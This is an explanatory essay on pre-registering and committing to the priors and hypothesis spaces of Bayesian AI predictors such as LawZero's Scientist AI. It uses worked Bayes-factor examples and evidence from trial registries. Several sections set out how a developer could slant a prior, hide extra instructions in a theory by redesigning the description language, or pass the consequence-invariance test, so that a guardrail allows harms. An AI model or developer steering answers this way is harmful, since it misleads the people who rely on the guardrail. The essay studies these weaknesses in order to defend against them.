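# Pre-registration and public commitment to priors and hypothesis spaces for AI predictors

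## What is a prior in an AI predictor, and why fix it in advance?

An AI predictor takes a question about the world and returns a probability, such as the chance that a drug damages the liver or that a piece of software opens a security hole. A Bayesian predictor combines data with a prior, which is a set of starting assumptions about which explanations are likely. The developer, meaning whoever builds the predictor and chooses its prior, data and code, can get a different answer from the same data by choosing a different prior. One possible safeguard is pre-registration, in which the developer files a dated, unalterable record of the prior before anyone asks a question. Another is a commitment, in which the developer publishes a value that prevents them from later replacing the text that states the prior, whether that text is public or still hidden. Scientists already register study plans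 in advance, and cryptographers already commit to secret values.

### Bayes' rule and its parts

Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a new compound is toxic. Among similar compounds, one in four is. That figure supplies the prior, the probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before taking the data into account. The chemist then runs a cell test that comes out positive for 90 per cent of toxic compounds and, by error, for 10 per cent of harmless ones. The result is positive. Bayes' rule tells the chemist how to revise the prior:

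P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The predictor multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to one.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a positive test | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Harmless | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

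The last column is the posterior, the probabilities after Bayes' rule updates the prior on the data. To forecast the next test, a Bayesian averages the predictions of both hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, rather than using only the likelier one. This gives 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70, or a 70 per cent chance of another positive.

The table's two rows make up the hypothesis space, the set of explanations to which the predictor can give a probability above zero. Neither row covers the possibility that the test kits were contaminated and turn every sample positive. A hypothesis outside the space has a prior of zero, and zero times anything is zero, so ten positive tests in a row would drive the probability of toxicity towards one even if contamination were the true cause.

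Open-ended questions have endlessly many possible explanations, so no computer can consider them all. A practical predictor therefore needs a hypothesis generator, a program or network that proposes which hypotheses to consider for a given question. It also needs a prior for theories that have no track record of similar cases. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use a prior that favours brevity. It halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. However, the number of bits depends on the language in which one writes the theory, and they call the choice of language an important question without settling it. Even this seemingly neutral rule therefore involves a design choice that could defensibly have been different.

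### The Scientist AI

That prior belongs to a design called the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. They worry that today's systems, which learn by imitating people and by earning approval for their answers, may pick up goals that nobody specified. The Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. The 2025 proposal divided it into a world model, which generates theories, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026; current version July 2026) gives the design a mathematical form and somewhat different parts.

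A process called contextualization first rewrites most texts in the training data as records that somebody said something. "The Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain source made that claim in a certain year, which is true whatever the shape of the Earth. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis whose probability the system must estimate. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an internet flooded with flat-Earth texts. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who make it.

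A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to answer questions. P₀ is the prior over causal models (programs that specify how each fact depends on others), and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. The posterior is Pₙ = P₀( · | Dₙ). Given a question y and a context x, the Predictor returns a number Q(y | x), its estimate of Pₙ(y | x). Training minimises a penalty that is zero only when Q agrees with Pₙ on every question. The dataset stays fixed throughout the training run. If the Predictor's answers later affect the world, records of those effects may be added only to a larger dataset for a new run.

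In this design, the Explainer generates hypotheses by proposing a small set of statements relevant to a given question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the statements, and the system can average over several sets to reach its answer. Whenever a source asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the hypothesis that the claim is true.

The Scaffold is ordinary code that surrounds these components and decides what to release. It includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a harm the designers have named. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. The same mechanism could vet the actions of other AI systems.

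Much of this is still a plan. The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualization but no algorithm for it, and Fornasiere and colleagues said in March 2026 that the work was under way, with much still to do.

### Why one right answer should leave no room for goals

Under probability theory, a fixed prior and dataset determine exactly one posterior for each well-posed question. Bengio and colleagues based their 2025 argument against hidden goals on this fact. If several answers were equally correct, a predictor could favour one for its effects without losing accuracy. Because only one is correct, favouring any other is an error, and training pushes against errors.

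A question may rest on a premise that has zero probability under the prior and data. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, and any number satisfies the training objective. In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail therefore rejects such questions.

The other gap arises when an answer changes the outcome it predicts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. Announcing 10 per cent would make the probability 10 per cent, and announcing 90 per cent would make it 90 per cent. An answer of 80 per cent would also prove correct, though precariously. The 2026 Scientist AI handles this by asking the Predictor what the probability would be if the system released the number q, a hypothetical question with a single answer. The Scaffold then chooses q under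 written and audited criteria, which may include a preference for the less harmful option.

Heitzig thinks any leeway in that choice gives the system a way to influence the outcome, and proposes a rule fixed in advance. The system would report the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however a reader narrows it down. For the founder, with a starting point of 40 per cent, this yields the values from 10 to about 26 per cent and a few scattered points above them, but neither 80 nor 90. A variant that treats all self-fulfilling answers alike yields the whole range from 10 to 90 per cent. Both rules leave the system nothing to choose, but the developer must still choose between them, and that affects whether the founder gets a discouraging answer or a noncommittal one.

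Real training never reaches the exact posterior, so the 2026 paper also needs an argument about imperfect Predictors. Its main theorem groups them by the size of their training penalty and bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous one by a product of two factors. These are the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any penalty level before training and the most by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. The figure is only an illustration, since the theorem does not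 assume independence and nobody can compute either factor in practice.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. It adds that the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse by people.

### What the argument takes for granted

The posterior is unique only for a given prior and dataset. With a different prior, a different number becomes the right answer, and training pushes the Predictor towards it just as hard. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" only in the sense that its answers depend on the prior, the range of models and the data, and not on the consequences of those answers. They note that a bad prior can still make such a Predictor wrong.

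They therefore list a neutral prior and dataset among the four ingredients of their safety case. The prior should be broad and express no aim beyond knowledge; for example, it could favour short descriptions. They concede that someone might engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior steers deployment towards harm, and their theorems do not cover this possibility. They think it would be hard to arrange the data to do this, and very unlikely to happen by accident. This is a fair answer about accidents but a weaker one about a developer with a commercial motive and months to work.

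The premise matters more than its place in a list of assumptions suggests, because the safety theorem uses the posterior to measure danger. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it would raise the probability of harm too far *according to Pₙ*. In the chemist's example, suppose a guardrail blocks any compound with more than a 10 per cent chance of being toxic. With a prior of 25 per cent, the positive test leads to a posterior of 75 per cent, and the guardrail blocks the compound. With a prior of 1 per cent, the same test leads to a posterior of about 8 per cent, and the compound passes. The Predictor in the second case has made no error by the standard of its training, and the theorem does not count it as dangerous.

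The 2026 paper does answer a related worry, that the posterior might favour an explanation of the data involving a malicious agent. It argues that such an explanation would show up when users query the system's reasons, and would raise the predicted harm and so make the guardrail stricter. This reply works for a hazard that gets too much weight, but not for one that gets too little, since that would produce neither an alarming explanation nor a higher estimate of harm.

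A similar asymmetry affects the Explainer. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that only the component that estimates probabilities has to be neutral, since it checks whatever the generator proposes, as a judge weighs a prosecutor's arguments. But it can't score an argument that the generator never proposes. The 2026 prior formally gives every causal model some probability above zero, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a network may give too little weight to a good theory until its search finds it. As a partial remedy, they suggested feeding the system all existing scientific theories. If a developer publishes the prior but keeps the generator private, part of the hypothesis space remains under private control.

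#### Why consequence-invariance misses a slanted prior

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues contains a formal test, called consequence-invariance, that might seem to solve the problem. It is meant to express mathematically that a Predictor has no stake in what happens after it answers. The test relabels possible futures, for example by swapping every world in which outcome A occurs with one in which outcome B occurs, while leaving the past unchanged. It allows only relabellings that preserve all prior probabilities. A Predictor passes if it answers every relabelled question as it answered the original, so it fails if it favours A over B when the prior and the data treat them alike.

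A developer could instead slant the prior by giving A a probability of 90 per cent with no evidence about A or B. Swapping A and B would then change the prior, so the test no longer admits that relabelling and never compares the pair. The Predictor answers "90 per cent" and passes. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior always passes, and their proof requires only that the admitted relabellings leave the prior unchanged. The proof therefore also holds for a slanted prior. They write that the definition provides "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior".

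One of their examples shows how much depends on the prior. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast becomes the actual chance of an upward move if it lies between a quarter and three quarters. A forecaster could steer the number to +5 by making "up" more likely whenever the number is lower and "down" more likely whenever it is higher. If the prior treats all possible forecasts evenly, the test rules this out, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. But in a footnote they consider a prior that puts all its weight on one particular set of self-fulfilling forecasts. The mirror image of that set has a prior of zero, so the test drops the comparison, and a Predictor that repeats the favoured forecasts passes, even if they lead to +5. They conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

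Refining the consequence-invariance test would not help it catch a slanted prior, because the test is meant to detect preferences that training adds to the target, and the prior is part of the target. Under the 2025 proposal, a classifier that artificially counts one class double has a preference. By that standard, a slanted prior is also a preference, and it belongs to the developer.

### Three moments at which steering can happen

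Steering means choosing the prior, hypothesis space, data or code to bias the predictor's answers in a direction the developer wants. How much a published commitment can do about steering depends on when the developer makes that choice.

A developer can slant a prior before committing to it. During the design period, the developer picks the language used to measure the length of theories, decides which records count as direct measurements and which as mere claims, and names the harms that the guardrail looks for. Developers usually know what sort of questions will come. A chemical company that builds a predictor, for example, can expect questions about its own compounds. If it slants the prior with those questions in mind, committing to the prior preserves the slant. Publishing the prior lets outsiders inspect it, but only if they can read it. They can read a prior written by hand, but a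 prior learned in training sits in network weights, which are much harder to read. Learned priors are likely to come first, since the short-term plan of 2025 was to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail, although the 2026 design rules out starting the full Predictor from a pre-trained model.

After the commitment but before a user asks a question, the developer could change the system by retraining the network, switching to another saved version or editing the Scaffold, without updating the published record. Some of these changes are legitimate, because the design provides for new runs on larger datasets. Users therefore need a way to tell declared updates from undeclared ones, and to check that the system answering them is the one the developer published.

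Once the developer knows the question, they can make choices that lead to the answer they want. The plainest case is choosing the 1 per cent prior after seeing the positive test, which fixing the prior beforehand rules out. Even if the committed Predictor doesn't change, subtler choices remain open after the question arrives unless the developer fixed them in advance too. Someone decides what context to supply with the question and how many sets of hypotheses the Explainer samples. Because the sampling is random, someone can also rerun it until it gives a convenient average. The Scaffold may have several self-fulfilling answers to choose from, or may withhold an unwelcome one.

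## How far can the choice of prior change an answer?

A prior works as a multiplier. To compare two hypotheses, H₁ and H₀, divide Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other. The term P(data) cancels, which leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₀ | data) = [P(H₁) / P(H₀)] × [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)]

The Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other. In the chemist's example, a positive test is nine times as probable for a toxic compound as for a harmless one, so the Bayes factor is 9. A positive result turns odds of 1 to 3 into 9 to 3 under the 25 per cent prior, and odds of 1 to 99 into 9 to 99 under the 1 per cent prior. The two sets of odds differ by a factor of 33 both before and after the test.

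By choosing the prior odds, a developer can get any posterior between zero and one from the same test. An outsider who knows the Bayes factor can correct for this by multiplying it by their own prior odds. This works for the chemist because each hypothesis implies an exact chance of a positive test, but it fails when a hypothesis leaves some quantity unspecified.

### A setting that reverses the evidence

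The hypothesis that a drug has some effect doesn't specify the size of the effect. To calculate the probability of the data under this hypothesis, a Bayesian averages over the possible sizes, weighted by a prior over sizes. The Bayes factor therefore depends on this prior. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, uses this to challenge the view that Bayes factors measure evidence objectively.

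Lovric considers n measurements from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. Under H₀ the mean is exactly zero. Under H₁ it is not, and the prior over its value is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The result of the study is z, the average of the measurements multiplied by √n. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is:

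BF₀₁ = √(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ² / (1 + nτ²)]

A value above 1 favours no effect, and a value below 1 favours an effect. Take a study with n = 50 and z = 2, which is just significant by the usual 5 per cent standard (p = 0.046). Two analysts choose different values of τ:

| Prior standard deviation τ | nτ² | Square root | Exponential | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 | 5.74 | 0.144 | 0.83 |
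| 1.5 | 112.5 | 10.65 | 0.138 | 1.47 |

One analyst concludes that the data favour an effect, and the other concludes that they favour no effect. The wider prior puts more weight on large effects, which fit the data badly, and this lowers the average for H₁. In the formula, the square root grows without limit as τ grows, while the exponential levels off, so a wide enough prior makes any fixed result favour no effect.

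The reversal happens where the Bayes factor equals 1. Writing k for nτ², Lovric shows that this flip point k* satisfies:

(1 + k*) ln(1 + k*) = z²k*

The equation has exactly one positive solution whenever z is above 1 or below −1, which includes every result significant at the 5 per cent level. For z = 2 the solution is about 49.44. With 50 measurements, this gives τ = √(49.44/50), or about 0.99.

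The choice of prior can push the answer further towards no effect than towards an effect. The Bayes factor reaches its minimum at k = z² − 1, which for this study means a τ of about 0.24 and a Bayes factor of 0.45. These data can therefore favour an effect by at most about 2.2 to 1, whatever the choice of τ, but there is no limit to how strongly they can favour no effect. This asymmetry helps a developer who wants to report that a side effect is absent.

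The reversal in this small study is less alarming than it sounds, because from even prior odds the two analysts put the probability of no effect at 45 and 59 per cent, and neither figure supports a firm conclusion. Reversing a stronger result takes a wider prior. With z = 3 and 50 measurements, the flip point is at a τ of 12.7, which would be hard to defend. But the flip point depends on nτ², so for the same z, a larger study reverses at a narrower prior. With 5,000 measurements, z = 3 reverses at a τ of about 1.27.

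Lovric's large example is a trial with 5,000 measurements and z = 1.96. Its flip point is a τ of only 0.09. The last column below converts the Bayes factors into probabilities, assuming even prior odds.

| Prior standard deviation τ | Bayes factor for no effect | Probability of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 62% |
| 0.707 | 7.3 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 10.4 | 9% |
| 2.0 | 20.7 | 5% |

The Bayes factors span a 33-fold range. If the effect were liver damage and a guardrail blocked any drug with more than a 10 per cent chance of causing it, the guardrail would block this drug with a τ of 0.707 and allow it with a τ of 1.0. The value 0.707 is also the default scale in JASP, a widely used statistics program, although JASP applies it to a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails. Lovric finds similar reversals with the Cauchy. For z = 2 and n = 50, a scale of 0.6 gives a Bayes factor of 0.9,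 the default scale gives almost exactly 1, and a scale of 1.0 gives 1.3.

Statisticians have long known that results depend on priors, but Lovric argues that here the prior changes the direction of the evidence and not only its strength. More importantly, the problem is specific to asking whether an effect is exactly zero. If someone asks the analysts in the large trial how big the effect is, assuming there is one, a τ of 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.026 and a τ of 2.0 gives 0.028. The wording of a question can therefore matter as much as the prior.

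The example also shows why a modest-sounding prior may not be neutral. The analyst with the largest τ in the table is the most confident that there is no effect, even though Lovric describes a large τ as openness to large effects and a small τ as scepticism about them. Reporting answers for several values of τ would reveal this problem, if the developer listed those values in advance.

### Priors that favour short descriptions

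In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that the Scientist AI's preference for short theories would count against theories with hidden agendas, which might explain the data well but also contain instructions that serve a separate goal. Even ten bits of such instructions would divide a theory's prior probability by 1,024, and elaborate instructions would take many more bits. Bengio and colleagues expect a further penalty because the instructions may also make the theory's predictions worse, but they write that the threat needs more research.

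A developer can remove this penalty by choosing a suitable language. Suppose that an honest theory takes 100 bits to write down, and the same theory with hidden instructions takes 110. The developer can design a new language in which every description starts with one extra bit. If that bit is 0, the rest keeps its old meaning, and if it is 1, the hidden instructions are added to that meaning. Both theories now take 101 bits, so the prior gives them equal probability. Every ordinary theory is also one bit longer, so the odds among ordinary theories are unchanged. The predictor's answers can change only on questions where the hidden instructions make a difference.

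The ten bits are now in the definition of the language, where a reader could find them if the definition is public and short. But a natural language has no short definition, and Bengio and colleagues want theories to be expressible in natural language as well as in mathematics and code. English makes some theories shorter by accident. For example, if a company's new compound has only a long chemical name, a theory that blames it for an illness is longer than an equally simple theory that blames aspirin.

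#### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Changing the language used to define a prior has a limited effect. Take two languages, U and V, that can each express any computer program. The invariance theorem holds that the shortest description of anything in U is at most c bits longer than its shortest description in V. Here c is the length of a translator for V written in U, and it is the same for every object. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* why this is reassuring for prediction. When a predictor with a prior based on description length forecasts a sequence that follows a computable rule, the length of the rule limits the number of wrong forecasts, and changing the language changes that limit only by a constant.

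Suppose a slanted prior gives every hypothesis at least 1/1,024 of its weight under a neutral prior. Every possible sequence of observations then gets at least 1/1,024 of its neutral probability, because that probability is a weighted sum over hypotheses. The slanted predictor can therefore lose at most ten bits of accuracy in total relative to the neutral one. It could lose them by giving 40 per cent to about 31 events that happen and that the neutral predictor gave 50 per cent, or by giving one in a thousand to a single disaster that happens and that the neutral predictor rated nearly certain. Ten bits is a tiny loss over millions of forecasts, but a developer who wants to protect a product may need to change only one answer.

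The constant can also be large. A 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10³⁰. Leike and Hutter point out that if a language has no programs shorter than m bits, the theorem can't guarantee fewer than m errors.

Leike and Hutter considered two ways to choose a language without being arbitrary. The first, which Markus Müller tried in 2010, is to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another and find a stable set of weights, but no such set exists. The second is to require short translators to and from some reference language. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference language.

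#### A prior that evidence can't correct

Leike and Hutter proved that no general invariance theorem is possible for systems that act. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent from 2000, which has a prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing.

One prior puts about 99 per cent of its weight on an environment that looks normal while the agent obeys a particular rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. The other 1 per cent goes to a standard mixture of environments. As long as the agent obeys, both predict the same observations, so the Bayes factor between them stays at 1 and the weights do not change. The agent keeps to the rule unless its expected reward for obeying falls to about 1 per cent of the maximum.

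Such a prior can look ordinary. Leike and Hutter calculate that ordinary programs need only seven extra bits to run in the language that defines it. A translator in the other direction has to include the rule, but a rule like "do nothing" is short. In one of their examples, a dogmatic AIXI that earns a reward for each correct prediction gets only a third of binary digits right, worse than guessing.

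The result doesn't carry over directly to the Scientist AI's Predictor, because the Predictor earns no rewards and even AIXI predicts well if it optimizes only for its next step. But a guardrail can have a similar problem. If its prior wrongly treats a certain kind of answer as disastrous, it blocks all such answers, so the dataset never includes a harmless release and the error can last indefinitely. The opposite error, treating harmful answers as safe, does produce evidence once the answers are released, but only after the harm.

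*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and adds that deliberate exploration reduces the problem. Leike and Hutter are more wary of exploration, because the exploring agent they discuss has to take actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous, which are the actions a guardrail is meant to prevent.

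### When data outweigh the prior

If the chemist can repeat the test, and the errors are independent, the two priors soon lead to nearly the same answer:

| Positive tests in a row | Posterior from a 25% prior | Posterior from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 1 | 75% | 8% |
| 2 | 96% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 88% |
| 4 | 99.95% | 98.5% |

The odds still differ by a factor of 33 in every row, but that stops mattering because each test multiplies both sets of odds by nine. Four such tests would also outweigh a ten-bit slant, which is a factor of 1,024, since 9⁴ is 6,561. If each test were right only 55 per cent of the time, it would take about 174 tests on average to make up a factor of 33.

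Lovric's large trial follows the same pattern. If ten times as many measurements gave the same average, z would rise to 6.2. The odds in favour of an effect would then be about 17 million to 1 with a τ of 0.05 and 490,000 to 1 with a τ of 2.0. The analysts' odds would still differ by a factor of 34, but they would no longer disagree about whether there is an effect.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out two general theorems about this process. Joseph Doob showed in 1949 that a Bayesian who sees an endless series of independent observations becomes certain of the true hypothesis. His theorem requires that different hypotheses imply different patterns of observations, and it makes an exception for truths to which the prior gives no probability.

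In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed that if two Bayesians agree on which events have zero probability (mutual absolute continuity), their forecasts merge as they see more of the same data. The largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. For a coin of unknown bias, this covers the next toss and also the share of heads in all later tosses.

In theory, the Scientist AI meets this condition, because the prior in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues does not rule out any causal model in its class. Two developers who use the same class of models, but measure a model's length in different languages, would agree on what is impossible. With enough data, their systems would make the same forecasts. Commitment to the prior would therefore be unnecessary if data were endless and every question were about forecasting something observable.

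### Where the prior keeps its influence

The theorems put no limit on how much data agreement may require. Each training run of the Scientist AI uses a fixed dataset, so more computing power brings the Predictor closer to the posterior but does not reduce the prior's influence on that posterior. The 2026 paper leaves open whether a finite dataset contains enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards. The questions that matter most to a guardrail often concern new products or rare disasters. Few records exist for these, so the prior has the most influence on the answers.

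Excluded hypotheses are a harder problem, because no amount of data can raise a prior of zero. Doob's theorem still holds, but its guarantee doesn't cover hypotheses that the prior rules out. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for opinions to merge.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) also points out that Blackwell and Dubins's guarantee, on its usual reading, concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. A forecaster can be sure that a rival will come to agree, and both can still be wrong if the truth lies outside what they consider possible. Bengio and colleagues assume that their class contains at least one correct model, arguing that computer code and natural language can express every known scientific theory. This doesn't help if the network's search never finds the right theory.

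The prior still matters, however much data there is, when hypotheses predict the same observations. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which one causal model derives a mass in pounds from the mass in kilograms and another does the reverse. No data can separate them, but it doesn't matter which is right. In other cases it does. Suppose that patients who take a certain drug often develop liver damage. The drug may cause the damage, or the illness it is prescribed for may. If both hypotheses fit the medical records equally well, the Bayes factor is 1 however many records there are, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still applies, so two Bayesians will come to agree about future records of the same kind, but they may never agree about what would happen if a healthy person took the drug. An experiment that assigned the drug at random could settle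 the question.

A guardrail mostly has to answer this second kind of question, about what would follow from an action. Bengio and colleagues try to narrow the gap by requiring that every future event follow a causal mechanism already at work in some past event. This limits the ways a theory can match the past and then diverge, but the requirement is itself a choice about the hypothesis space. They also treat people's intentions and beliefs as unobservable, and accept that a predictor can at best estimate how probable they are.

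The same problem weakens the argument about hidden instructions. Existing data would count against instructions that changed the theory's predictions about it. But if the instructions apply only in a situation the data doesn't include, their length is all that counts against them, and the developer's choice of language can cancel that penalty.

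## What has registering plans in advance achieved in science?

Anyone who analyses an experiment makes dozens of choices that could defensibly have gone another way, such as which participants to exclude or which outcome to treat as the main one. Scientists who make these choices after seeing the data can drift towards the result they hoped for, sometimes without intending it. Pre-registration is supposed to stop this, and medical researchers have used it on a large scale since about 2000. Their experience is a useful guide for AI predictors because the people who registered plans often had a stake in the answer.

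### How late choices mislead

Most research on pre-registration concerns tests of statistical significance. A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect. This 5 per cent error rate holds for a single test chosen beforehand. If a drug does nothing and a researcher measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the researcher reports only a significant outcome, the error rate will still appear to be 5 per cent.

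This is one form of p-hacking, which means trying different outcomes, exclusions or statistical models until a result is significant. Researchers may also present a hypothesis they thought of after seeing the results as one they had predicted. Journals make these problems worse by preferring to publish significant results, which is called publication bias.

Bayesian methods don't remove the problem. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether someone thought of a hypothesis before or after seeing the data, but the posterior will be wrong if readers see one favourable outcome and don't know about the other 19. An analyst can also choose the prior after seeing the data, and that choice alone can reverse which hypothesis the evidence favours, as in Lovric's example.

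### From registries to registered reports

A trial registry is a public database in which investigators record a study's purpose, design and main outcomes. A 1997 US law created one such registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and many medical journals later made registration a condition of publication. Compliance grew slowly. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimated that the share of trials that were registered rose from 25 per cent in 2005 to 52 per cent in 2015.

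A pre-analysis plan goes further and specifies how the researchers will process the data and test each hypothesis. Psychologists usually mean such a plan by "pre-registration", but economists may not. The American Economic Association's registry, which opened in 2013, requires only a bare outline and makes the plan optional.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the study whatever the results. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to accept registered reports, but the *European Journal of Parapsychology* had run a prototype from 1976 to 1992, as Wiseman and Watt (2026) recount in *Study preregistration*.

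### Fewer positive results

If pre-registration prevents p-hacking, registered studies should report fewer successes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only two found such a benefit.

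Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, those twelve might have counted as successes.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary articles. Wiseman and Watt describe two further comparisons that mixed registered reports with studies from ordinary registries and found smaller gaps, of 64 against 79 per cent and 48 against 66 per cent. A comparison limited to studies from ordinary registries found no significant difference.

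Wiseman and Watt studied a registry for experiments on psychic abilities, which Watt helped found in 2012. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study, and almost every submission has needed revision. Once testing starts, researchers can't change or withdraw the plan. The data supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in registered experiments, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered experiments from the same journals.

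The table gives the share of positive results in five of these comparisons. The definition of a positive result differs between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Comparison | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials, from 2000 and before | 8% | 57% |
| Psychology, registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, ordinary registries | about 68% | about 68% |
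| Parapsychology, registered reports of 1976–1992 | 8% | 28% |
| Parapsychology, reviewed registry since 2012 | 16% | 47% |

The parapsychology figures are informative because many scientists think the true effects are zero. If so, only about five hypotheses in 100 should pass a 5 per cent test by luck. The unregistered experiments supported hypotheses at nine times that rate, and the registered ones still did so at three times that rate. Registration can't prevent faults in the experiment itself, such as participants picking up the answer through ordinary senses. It also can't make researchers report their results. Wiseman and Watt note that eight of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry had yet to return results and five had been discontinued.

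### Did registration cause the difference?

None of these comparisons randomly assigned studies to registration. Researchers who choose to register may be more careful, or may study less promising ideas. Many of the registered reports in Scheel's sample were attempts to repeat earlier findings, which may succeed less often than original studies. In registered reports, the promise of publication also stops the journal from favouring positive results, while the fixed plan stops the author from p-hacking. The gap between 44 and 96 per cent therefore can't show how much fixing the plan achieved by itself.

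Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain their result. They found some other explanations unlikely. For example, about 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later drugs were not tested against other drugs more often. But routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the funder had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't establish a causal link.

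Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Their investigators must have registered them while they were already running. Registration could still have stopped the investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't explain how they designed the trials.

Studies of registration requirements are better evidence of causation, because a requirement also binds researchers who would not have volunteered. Fang and Humphreys (2015) found no change in how published results clustered around the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. But Oostrom (2022) compared trials of the same drugs with different sponsors, and found that registration requirements reduced the advantage a drug has when its own maker pays for the trial. Oostrom's finding is more relevant to AI predictors,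 because a developer that answers questions about its own products is in much the same position as a drug company.

### A registration without a plan

The details researchers register seem to matter more than the act of registering. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of the 314 articles, 83 counted as pre-registered, and only 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan. The definition of pre-registration was loose, requiring only that researchers register a trial before it ended. Only 29 articles would have qualified if registration had to come before the trial began.

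One of their methods, a caliper test, compares the number of results just above the threshold for significance with the number just below it. P-hacking should leave a surplus just above the threshold. With registration alone, the share of results above the threshold was two percentage points lower, a difference well within the range of chance. Publication bias was also almost unchanged. Journals were about 1.65 times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one when the trial was registered, and 1.67 times when it was not.

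Registered trials with a plan looked better than those without one on two measures. The share of results just above the 5 per cent threshold was about ten percentage points lower, and the estimate for publication bias was 1.38 rather than 2.09.

This is weaker support for detailed plans than it first appears. Brodeur and colleagues describe their analysis of plans as exploratory because they hadn't registered it. They also found no difference at the 10 per cent threshold. Most importantly, when they included all the trials, those with a plan did better than registered trials without one but no better than unregistered trials. The gap between the registered trials might therefore reflect something unusual about economists who register a trial and leave out the plan. They add that plans might lose their value if journals made them compulsory, since authors could then write them just to satisfy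 the rule.

Vague registrations are part of the problem, because an economist who registers "health outcomes" rather than the incidence of cardiac arrest can later choose almost any medical measurement. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles used outcomes that did not appear in the registration.

### Plans that researchers did not follow

A plan restrains its author only if somebody compares it with the result. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors openly declared the change.

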